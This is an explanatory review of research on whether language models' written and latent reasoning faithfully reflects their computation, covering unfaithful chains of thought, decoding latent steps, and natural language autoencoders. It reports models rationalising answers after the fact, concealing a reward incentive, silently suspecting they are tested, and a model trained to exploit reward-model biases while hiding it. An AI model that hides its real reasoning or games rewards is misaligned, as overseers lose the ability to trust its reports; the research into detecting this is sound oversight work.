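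A pair counted as unfaithful if the model gave the same answer at least about 15 times out of 20 and also leaned towards that answer on similar questions. The rates ranged from about 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short limit on its reasoning to nearly 20% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had a rate of 5%. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Some of the chains could have been valid on their own, and a reader who saw only one might find nothing wrong with it. In one pair, a model used the area within the city limits to argue that a city was smaller, and a larger measurement to argue the opposite. The researchers found such switches of argument in 2% to 33% of the pairs they examined by hand, depending on the model.

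False or inconsistent facts were more common in most models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films in its reasoning mode, it answered yes 25 times out of 25 to one question and 23 times out of 25 to its opposite, giving one film different dates to fit. In 84% of the pairs examined from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without that mode, the model repeated the same reasoning for both questions but wrongly gave the same yes or no answer. Much of its overall rate of 16% may therefore come from answers that contradict their reasoning.

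It is also uncertain whether the steps produced the answer or the answer shaped the steps. Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then determine its answer. In that case, the steps would have produced the answer, and the error would come from faulty recall. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain everything, because models lean towards yes or no across whole groups of questions. They also found traces of these leanings in the models' activations before the steps began.

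### Was the answer settled before the first step?

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied those early activations in five small models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. They took the activation at the last token before the chain, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They computed the average activation before a final yes and the average before a final no, then subtracted one from the other to get a direction that separates the two answers. They then measured how closely the activations for new questions lined up with that direction.

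They report accuracy as the area under a curve (AUC), which is the chance that a question the model later answers "yes" scores higher than one it later answers "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the AUC was above 0.98 in every model. For logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

A model could have an answer from the start and still derive it properly, much as someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 can work it out on paper. Cox and colleagues therefore replaced chains with three dots to see whether the models needed them. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed no more than 20% of the time. But when they used a chain containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. So a misleading chain could change the models'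 answers even on questions they didn't need a chain to answer.

The researchers also pushed the activations along the yes-or-no direction while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one case, the model called Lionel Messi a basketball player to support its new answer. In others, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow. Because these chains of steps were invalid, they show that a model can write steps to support an imposed answer, but not how it normally produces a sound chain.

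Cox and colleagues also kept intervening on the model until it had written its final answer, so they may have affected the choice of answer directly rather than an earlier commitment to one. They had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tested.

### Sound chains from networks built for the purpose

Nobody has a complete account of how a large model reaches its answers, so it is hard to tell which of these tests is right about one. Wang and colleagues trained small networks on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. These networks are easier to study because researchers can find out whether a network calculates the last number from the middle expression or from the first.

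Wang and colleagues call a chain consistent if each part follows from the one before. Stepwise reasoning is a stricter standard, because the answer must still follow from the middle expression after an experimenter changes it.

Ordinary training was not guaranteed to produce stepwise reasoning. If every chain in the training data is correct, a network can predict the final number equally well from 2 × 9 − 19 or from the middle expression, 18 − 19. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks trained on clean data used the middle expression because training favoured the simpler rule, which needs one operation instead of two.

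They tested this by making the first expression harder, in the form (a + b) × c − d, so that a network needed three operations to skip the middle. Networks trained on these chains began to ignore the middle expressions only when those expressions contained more errors than before. Swapping the positions of the two expressions showed that their difference in difficulty mattered, not their order.

The expression the network used could also change during training. In one run, 1% of the first expressions and 10% of the middle ones contained errors. The network used the middle expression at first. Later, when the two expressions disagreed, it spread its probabilities almost evenly over all 97 possible answers. Finally, it calculated the answer from the first expression. When the error rates were reversed, the network kept using the middle expression.

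These experiments show that next-token training alone can produce both procedures. We cannot infer from them how often large models skip their steps, because the networks had only three layers and were trained without the reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning models.

### Wrong steps before a right answer

In the reverse of the cosine problem, the model writes a wrong step but gives a right answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 cm instead of 13. It then adds 13 to the other sides, 5 and 12, and gets the correct perimeter of 30 cm without mentioning the change. Using 16 would have given 33 cm, so the 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written step.

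Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections of this kind in answers from five models on standard maths and science tests. They found them in at most about 2% of correct answers on any test, and in no more than 0.12% on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They suspect that the models had seen some of the questions in training and remembered the answers. These rates suggest that, at least for these models and tests, such errors are rarer than Barez and colleagues imply when they call them frequent in multi-step maths. Arcuschin and colleagues warn, however, that their method may have missed some.

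In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) deliberately created similar conflicts by inserting flawed reasoning into the chains of thought of 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems. To count as faithful, a model's reasoning and answer had to agree, or the model had to explain any change of position, both with and without the inserted text. The inserted reasoning also had to affect the model's later reasoning or its answer. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful.

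Most failures were conflicts between a model's reasoning and its answer, which a reader could have found by comparing the two, so the figure does not mean that half of all sound chains are post hoc rationales. A model that overrides a planted mistake may also be helping its user, although it should say that it has done so. Han and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness after they allowed for differences between models and tasks.

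### Four conditions for an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified that it matches the model's computation. They set out four criteria, which the table applies to the perimeter of the same triangle.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a chain could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step affects the conclusion | The model would answer 30 even if its steps gave the longest side as 20 |
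| Causal dependence | The conclusion comes from the stated reasoning | The model copies a total of 32 from a hint |
| Completeness | The chain includes every important cause | The chain does not mention the hint |
| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards of reasoning | The chain gives the longest side as 16 |

A teacher who marks the steps tests only whether they are sound. Barez and colleagues are not entirely consistent about soundness. They call all four criteria jointly necessary but also say that soundness is not strictly required. The second position makes more sense because it allows for cases like the pupil who forgot to carry but described the working accurately.

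Some researchers expect a model's written steps to leave out part of how it reached its answer, because a network can follow several routes at once, while a text presents one step after another. To answer 24 ÷ 3, for instance, a model might recall the fact, recognise 24 from the 8 times table and perform a division at the same time. The evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

They also surveyed 1,000 papers about chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, using GPT-4o to classify excerpts. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain accurately describing how the model worked. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers, 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems, and 3 of the 13 in law and finance. The survey suggests that many researchers rely on chains as explanations, though they did not test whether the chains in those papers were misleading.

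One objection is that requiring a model's written steps to be faithful may be too strict, since people's explanations are often unfaithful too. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents, while researchers often use chains of thought without that check. Training can also lead a model to conceal what it is doing. Researchers are free to examine a model's activations in ways that law and morality would not allow with a person's thoughts.

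### When a model cannot do without its steps

Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) offer a reason to trust some chains of thought more than others. As Barez and colleagues summarise the argument, some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing anything down, so the steps are part of the computation rather than a report on it. Similarly, someone multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper relies on the written digits, because few people can hold them all in mind.

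Experiments partly support the view that the steps produce the answer. On the algebra problems tested by Lanham and colleagues, accuracy rose from 28% without written steps to 43% with them. Replacing the steps with a row of dots gave no improvement, so the benefit did not come merely from the extra processing that more tokens allow. Rewording the steps made little difference, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the choice of words. The most likely source of the improvement is the content of the steps.

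Cox and colleagues found that writing steps raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90%. The model's early activations also predicted its answers less well on this task than on the other three. It seems to have worked out many of the answers while writing the steps.

However, a model can need extra tokens without needing their meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained with meaningless filler used it to solve problems they had previously failed. Other models trained on corrupted steps performed about as well as models trained on correct ones. The necessity argument therefore requires testing the content of the steps as well as the benefit of writing them.

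A chain of thought can affect the answer without making it much more accurate. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point on a set of logic questions called LogiQA. Yet damaging the chain changed the answer more often on LogiQA than on any other set except the algebra problems.

The argument also applies only to problems that a model can solve in writing. The cosine of 23423 was probably too hard for Claude 3.5 Haiku even with written steps, and the model instead gave a number that fit the hint. Even when a model needs the steps to reach its answer, they may omit what led it to choose them, such as a professor's opinion in the prompt.

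Whether a model needs its steps also depends on the model. When Lanham and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same addition problems, the larger models more often reached the same answer with or without a chain of thought. A more capable model may therefore write the same sound steps as its predecessor but no longer need them to reach the answer.

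## If a correct chain of steps can be decoded from hidden states, did the model use it?

If a capable model no longer needs its written steps, its developers could leave them out. Latent reasoning models do much of their work without text, taking several extra steps as lists of numbers before they answer. Researchers can decode those numbers into words, and on school arithmetic they often get a correct worked solution. But as with a written solution, the decoded steps may be present without having produced the answer.

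### Steps without words

An ordinary language model reduces its final layer's activation to a single token before it starts on the next token. A latent reasoning model skips this reduction for a fixed number of steps, often six. Coconut uses the final layer's activation at one position, unchanged, as the input at the next position, while CODI passes it through a small extra network first. After the last latent step, the model returns to producing words and gives its answer.

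Both designs learn from worked solutions. Coconut's training starts with written steps and replaces them with latent ones in stages. CODI trains one model as both a teacher that writes out its steps and a student that uses latent ones. It pushes the student's activation just before the answer towards the teacher's.

With latent steps, a model doesn't have to write out its reasoning, and a list of numbers can hold more information than a word. The Coconut paper argued that the model could therefore keep several possible solutions open at once and gradually eliminate the bad ones.

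### Reading an activation as a word

A language model's last activation is a list of numbers, and the model has another such list for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A higher score makes the token more probable. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), and the lists for three tokens are (3, 0) for "30", (1, 2) for "40" and (−1, 1) for "whereas". The scores are 6, 4 and −1, which the model converts into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and almost zero.

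Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, makes the same comparison at a latent step, where the model passes its activation on without choosing a word. It produces a ranked list of candidate tokens.

In one arithmetic problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku. Over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. She spends 10 × 3 = 30 minutes on crosswords and 5 × 8 = 40 minutes on sudokus, or 70 minutes altogether. A version of Coconut built on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, answered 70. The table shows which numbers were among the three highest-ranked tokens at the marker that starts the latent reasoning and at each of the six latent steps.

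| Position | Decoded numbers | Matching part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 3, 10 | The numbers for the crosswords |
| Step 1 | 30, 20 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Step 2 | none | |
| Step 3 | 5, 8 | The numbers for the sudokus |
| Step 4 | 40, 44 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| Step 5 | 30 | The crossword total again |
| Step 6 | 70, 74 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

This is very close to what a pupil would write, and it is tempting to conclude that the model added 30 to 40.

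### Do the models need their latent steps?

Carmen's problem comes from experiments that two researchers published in 2026. They tested Coconut and CODI, each built on GPT-2 Small and on the larger Llama 3.2 1B. Before decoding anything, they checked whether the models needed their latent steps. They cut the latent reasoning short by inserting its end marker after zero to five steps, then compared the model's answer with the one it gave after all six.

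On arithmetic, the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI reached their final answers after an average of 69% and 54% of their latent steps, respectively. On two sets of logic puzzles, they needed at most 4% of the steps and usually gave the same answer with none. A version that wrote out its reasoning needed 98% of its steps on one set and 47% on the other.

A latent step could still help without changing the answer, so the researchers also replaced each step with its average over many problems, which removes whatever is specific to the current problem. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the logic puzzles but fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on arithmetic.

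*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports a similar result with one of the same sets of puzzles, which use made-up words. In a short example, Rex is a dax, all daxes are both wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets, and the model must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Coconut models built on four existing language models lost at most one percentage point of accuracy without their latent steps. The final answer was also the leading candidate from the start, whereas a model that worked through the puzzle would have shown "wug" before "blicket".

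But the result depended on how the model was trained. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on a simpler version of the puzzles, and these networks needed their latent steps. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without. Its latent steps also showed signs of holding several possible next steps at once, as Coconut's developers had proposed.

### Searching for a known solution

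The two researchers automated the reading of tables like Carmen's for arithmetic, where the latent steps clearly mattered. Their search works backwards from the correct answer. In Carmen's table, it finds 70, looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30 and 5 and 8 before the 40. A number counts as present if it is among the ten highest-ranked tokens. The search can also take starting numbers from the question.

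The search found a complete known solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. With ten candidates at every position, some matches could be coincidences, so the researchers also searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. When they tried five of these for each problem, they found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time, so coincidence explains few of the matches.

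Less of the working could be decoded from the other three models than from Coconut on GPT-2 Small. Usually, the results of their calculations could be decoded but not the numbers that went into them. When the search could not take those numbers from the question, it succeeded for only 8% to 17% of their correct answers. Longer solutions were also harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the success rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

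A failed search doesn't mean the model had no solution. In one problem, three people have 36, 46 and 40 crabs, and the known solution adds two of these numbers before adding the third. The latent steps contained 36, 46 and the total, 122, but no subtotal. The model may have added all three numbers at once.

The search also found a correct solution in the hidden states for 24% to 36% of wrong answers, so a correct chain of steps can be decodable even when the model's answer does not follow from it. In one problem, Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at first. The correct solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Both 40 and 60 were decodable, but the model's leading candidate and final answer was 140, the result of adding 40 instead of subtracting it.

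### Building a solution and testing it

Forward chaining, the researchers' second method, doesn't need a known solution. At each latent step, it treats the highest-ranked number as a result and lists calculations that could have produced it from earlier results, numbers decoded nearby and numbers in the question. For Carmen's 30, the candidates include both 10 × 3 and 5 × 8 − 10. For her 40, they include 5 × 8 and 30 + 10.

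To choose between candidate formulas, the method changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result matches the value each formula now gives. If Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, the first formula for 30 gives 60 and the second still gives 30. If she solves 9 sudokus instead of 8, the first still gives 30 and the second gives 35. The method tests each candidate on three altered prompts.

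In one example problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number given out is ten times what the two have together. One of CODI's latent steps decoded to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

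The wrong formula passed one of its three tests, so a rule that required only one pass could have accepted it. The right formula passed all three of its own tests, which changed only the 22 and the 5.

Forward chaining then works back from the model's answer, right or wrong, and links the steps that lead to it into a trace. The trace counts as verified if every step has passed enough tests.

### What a verified trace says about the answer

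With Coconut on GPT-2 Small, forward chaining verified a trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84% when each had to pass two, and 67% when each had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. This maximum gap sets a lower limit on the rate for wrong answers, and therefore an upper limit on the likelihood ratio.

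| Tests each step must pass | Correct answers with a verified trace | Wrong answers with a verified trace | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93% | at least 31% | at most 3.0 |
| 2 of 3 | 84% | at least 22% | at most 3.8 |
| 3 of 3 | 67% | at least 5% | at most 13 |

This model gets about a third of such arithmetic problems right, so before a trace is checked, the odds that an answer is correct are about 1 to 2. A verified trace could raise the probability from 0.33 to at most 0.60 under the loosest rule and 0.87 under the strictest. That could help someone decide which answers to recheck.

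However, this ratio measures evidence that the answer is right, not evidence that the model used the steps. Suppose a method always recovered exactly what the model had done. It would produce a verified trace for every answer, including Bailey's 140 (5 × 8 = 40, then 100 + 40 = 140). The likelihood ratio would then be 1, even though every trace was faithful.

The ratio could also be high if the model never used the steps. When a model represents a question well, it might be more likely both to encode the correct intermediate results and to answer correctly, even if it reaches the answer by another route. The traces would then predict correct answers without having helped to produce them.

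The two researchers think the models most likely learned to compress the expected solutions and still use them. Their averaging test supports this for arithmetic in general, because it shows that the latent steps contain something the models need. It does not show that the models need the 30 and the 40 specifically, or that a particular answer came from adding them.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

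Researchers faced this problem long before latent reasoning models existed. They often use a probe, a small separate program trained to predict a fact, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the fact is decodable. John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out in 2019 that a probe might succeed because it had learned the task itself. They proposed also training the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it could only memorise, and comparing the two scores.

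Vocabulary projection largely avoids that worry because it uses the model's own word lists and trains nothing new. But even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, not that the model used it. Similarly, if someone finds a report predicting a company's losses in its archive, that doesn't show that the directors read it.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked in other models for patterns that earlier researchers had found in Coconut and CODI. One of these models had extra positions before its answer, like a latent reasoning model, but filled them with fixed tokens learned in training instead of passing activations forward. On logic puzzles, it showed the same apparent search through several paths as Coconut. On arithmetic, its extra positions matched steps of the correct solution more often than CODI's latent steps did.

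Aswal and colleagues then removed the extra positions. The control model's accuracy on arithmetic fell by 5 percentage points, from 26.4% to 21.4%, while CODI's fell by about 16 points, from 41.8% to 25.6%. The control model depended less on its steps, even though they were easier to decode.

Forward chaining goes further than decoding because it changes the question. If the decoded number changes from 30 to 60 when Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, the model calculated that number from the question and did not produce it through a stray association. But changing the question can also affect the answer without going through the decoded number. Suppose one model adds 30 and 40 to get 70, and another calculates 70 directly from the question and separately holds a 30 and a 40 that it never uses. With 6 crosswords, both would hold 60 and 40 and answer 100. If both always calculate correctly,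 no change to the question alone could tell them apart.

### Changing a latent step directly

Researchers could tell the two models apart with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. This would let them change a latent step without changing the question. They could run Carmen's problem with 6 crosswords, copy the step that holds 60, and replace the 30 in the original run with it. The model that uses its steps would answer 60 + 40 = 100, and the other would still answer 70.

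In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues decoded the latent steps of CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and each member then recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The third latent step decoded to 8 and the fifth to 16.

When the researchers replaced either step with an average from other problems with the same intermediate result, accuracy did not change, but it fell when those problems had different results. They also replaced the fifth step to see whether the answer would change to the value they expected. For instance, if that step held 20 instead of 16, the team should have 28 members. The model gave the expected answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. The question was unchanged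 and still implied the original answer.

To test how much the latent steps could do alone, Cywinski and colleagues obscured the numbers in the question by averaging activations over many versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent steps raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Latent steps from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, so those results appear to be what the model uses from its latent steps. The remaining gap in accuracy suggests that the model also uses the question directly. The intermediate results were strongly decodable even in problems the model got wrong.

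The information that can be decoded from a model's hidden states can also differ from the information the model uses within a single run. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI network on chains of arithmetic that wrap round at 50. Each step multiplies the previous result by a new number and adds 1. For example, multiplying 6 by 9 and adding 1 gives 55, which wraps round to 5. Multiplying 5 by 3 and adding 1 then gives the final answer, 16.

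The intermediate result, here the 5, could be decoded at all six latent steps. Liang and Pan then changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and restored the original activation at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker before the latent steps could recover every answer. Restoring it recovered about 80% of answers at the first latent step and about 70% at the second. It recovered none at later steps, even though the 5 could be decoded there too.

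Some of those later copies may have been spares. In another test, Liang and Pan let the answer position draw on only one of these positions at a time, and each of the first four latent steps was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth steps could apparently supply the number when no other position did. When a network has several copies of a number, each copy can look unnecessary, just as each reason can when the manager has two sufficient reasons to dismiss someone.

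On problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results could be decoded. Liang and Pan link this to the numbers wrapping round at 50. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so a network can discard much of the information from earlier steps. When they used prime numbers instead of 50, multiplication preserved this information unless the multiplier was zero. Accuracy fell, and the intermediate results became hard to decode or disappeared.

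Aswal and colleagues argue against dividing latent steps into used and unused, because the size of their influence varies. They took all the latent steps from one question and patched them in together while the model worked on another. On logic puzzles this had almost no effect, but on arithmetic it often moved the output most of the way to the first question's answer. Patching strongly affected one variant of Coconut, trained with its stages partly mixed up, but the latent steps it used were lowering its accuracy, which rose from 30.8% to 39.1% when the researchers removed them.

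Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, and conclude from their own causal and geometric tests that latent steps contain compressed but faithful representations of reasoning. The patching results support this for some arithmetic problems, but not for the logic puzzles that models answered equally well without their latent steps.

### Small models that learned from worked solutions

Most of these experiments used models with about 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and some used networks of only a few layers. The models had also been trained on the kind of worked solution that researchers later looked for in their activations. CODI even trained the same network to write such solutions. It would be surprising if this training had left no readable traces, and the two researchers who developed forward chaining acknowledge that their encouraging results may come from it.

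Some evidence suggests that the traces could become harder to read. When the researchers moved Coconut from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.2 1B, the share of answers with a verified trace fell by up to 49 percentage points, though CODI's hardly changed. Cywinski and colleagues warn that models which learn latent reasoning only by trial and error, without written solutions to imitate, may represent their steps in ways that vocabulary projection cannot translate. Researchers could still swap latent steps between two problems and check whether the answers change to match, because patching does not require reading the steps first.

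## What do plain-language descriptions of a model's hidden states establish?

Vocabulary projection gives a list of single tokens, such as the 30 and the 40 in Carmen's problem, and a person has to work out how they fit together. Newer methods train a language model to describe an activation in sentences. These descriptions are much easier to read and can sound like the first model's own account of its thoughts, but a second model writes them afterwards. A description can therefore be fluent and suit the conversation without containing anything the first model used.

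### Training on reconstruction alone

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method of this kind at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

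‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original list of numbers and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns to get closer, and the verbaliser earns a reward for texts that help it do so.

The researchers report success as the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Reconstructions are scored by the share of the variance in activations that they explain. A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and their mean, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente's team evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8.

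The loss doesn't measure whether a description is true, or even whether it is in English, so a false sentence earns the same reward as a true one if it helps the reconstructor equally. The descriptions are readable mainly because of how training begins. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each, then trained both networks on those lists. This stage alone brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbaliser therefore first learned to describe activations from one model's guesses about what another would be thinking. In early experiments without this stage, some runs began producing garbled text even as their scores rose.

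### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions to test whether the descriptions matched anything that affected the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally rhymes this line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between those activations to the model's real one.

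With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The researchers count the edit as successful about half the time, since some lines came out garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". This suggests that the rabbit in the description corresponded to something that influenced the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may have made that word more likely without changing any plan. When the researchers replaced the activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 behaved as before.

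Another experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's hidden state, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they pushed that state in a random direction. The edit named no particular number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

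Descriptions have also led to discoveries that researchers could check in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

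The same team used descriptions to look for signs that models suspected they were being tested, which models do not always say. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions expressed this suspicion. By that measure, the suspicion appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those tests the model never wrote it. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test.

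These comparisons support using the measure to rank tests, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing did, partly because 50 positions cover very little of a long transcript.

An auditing exercise was a harder test of the method. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training), such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI investigators using an autoencoder could identify this hidden aim without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.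 The autoencoder helped them connect an odd behaviour to the biases but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder generated the false claim that the text mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". For the carrot couplet, its description quoted a line of verse that was not in the prompt. These false statements are usually close to the text's subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were also more reliable.

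The reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, though the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner first trained one autoencoder on deliberately implausible descriptions. After the rest of its training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder. Yet a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. Two autoencoders can therefore explain almost the same share of the variance while giving readers very different information.

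### The same score with the meanings swapped

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose a verbaliser correctly writes that a model expects a reward, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation almost perfectly from that description. If the verbaliser's output had "reward" and "penalty" swapped throughout, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, it would produce the same activation and get the same score. But a reader would now wrongly believe that the model expects a penalty.

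The argument works for any relabelling σ that turns each possible text into a different one and can be undone by σ⁻¹. If AV is the original verbaliser, the new one is σ ∘ AV, which writes a text and then relabels it. The new reconstructor is AR ∘ σ⁻¹, which undoes the relabelling and then rebuilds the activation. Together they give

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

Any score computed only from the activations and their reconstructions is therefore the same for both pairs, whether it is 0.7 or 0.99. What a reader learns depends on whether the reader and the verbaliser use words in the same way, which the score cannot measure.

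The proof shows that such pairs are possible, but not that training produces them. Both networks start from ordinary English, which makes a complete swap of meanings unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the verbaliser's exact wording probably didn't carry much hidden information. A consistent swap could still survive translation if the reconstructor also treated the French word for "penalty" as meaning a reward.

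The editing experiments are better evidence on this point. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model give more odd numbers, as the ordinary meanings of the words would suggest. If the two meanings had been swapped, the same edit would have made the model give fewer odd numbers.

### Picking the true account from a line-up

Denamganaï also measured what readers can learn from the descriptions, using 96 conversations for the model Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of several aspects, such as what the user had asked for, and then wrote up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims. One candidate version changed a story about shifting realities into one about time travel. Another language model, acting as judge, read the autoencoder's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation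 and chose the version, original or altered, that the description best supported.

The score is the average share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. But the true account can be identifiable even without the right description, because the rivals are all edits of the same text. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversations to find a floor. The gain is the share of the errors at that floor that the right description removes. Mayne and colleagues calculate the gain from explanations in the same way. The table gives the results for Qwen, and its last column comes from an easier test in which the rivals were true accounts of other conversations.

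| What the judge read | Score against altered accounts | Floor | Gain | Score against accounts of other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder's description | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12% | 0.857 |
| The conversation itself | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 0.970 |

The descriptions showed which conversation an activation came from, but they were little help in telling a true account of it from a nearly true one. Gemma's descriptions did better, but their gain of 26% was still far below what the judge got from the conversation itself.

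Denamganaï suggests that this follows from the training. The verbaliser learns to write texts that help rebuild one activation, and nothing rewards it for ruling out a false account of that activation. Some of the detail may also have been missing from the activation, or hard to extract. A probe that read the activation directly gained only 17%, and that gain became indistinguishable from zero when the true accounts were reworded.

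The line-ups are also a severe test because they depend on details at one position, whereas Fraser-Taliente's team advises reading for themes across several positions. That advice is sensible, but it limits what the descriptions can be used for. Someone investigating an AI agent may need to know whether it copied or deleted a file, and the theme would be the same in both cases.

### What the conversation cannot settle

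The conversation already contains the answers to these line-ups, so solving them doesn't require an autoencoder. Denamganaï separates truths that the transcript settles from truths about the model's processing. The model calculates the activation from the transcript, and the verbaliser writes the description from the activation. Each step can lose information about what the transcript settles but cannot add any. Someone who has read the transcript can therefore learn something new from the description only about the processing, such as what the model plans or which part of the prompt determined its answer.

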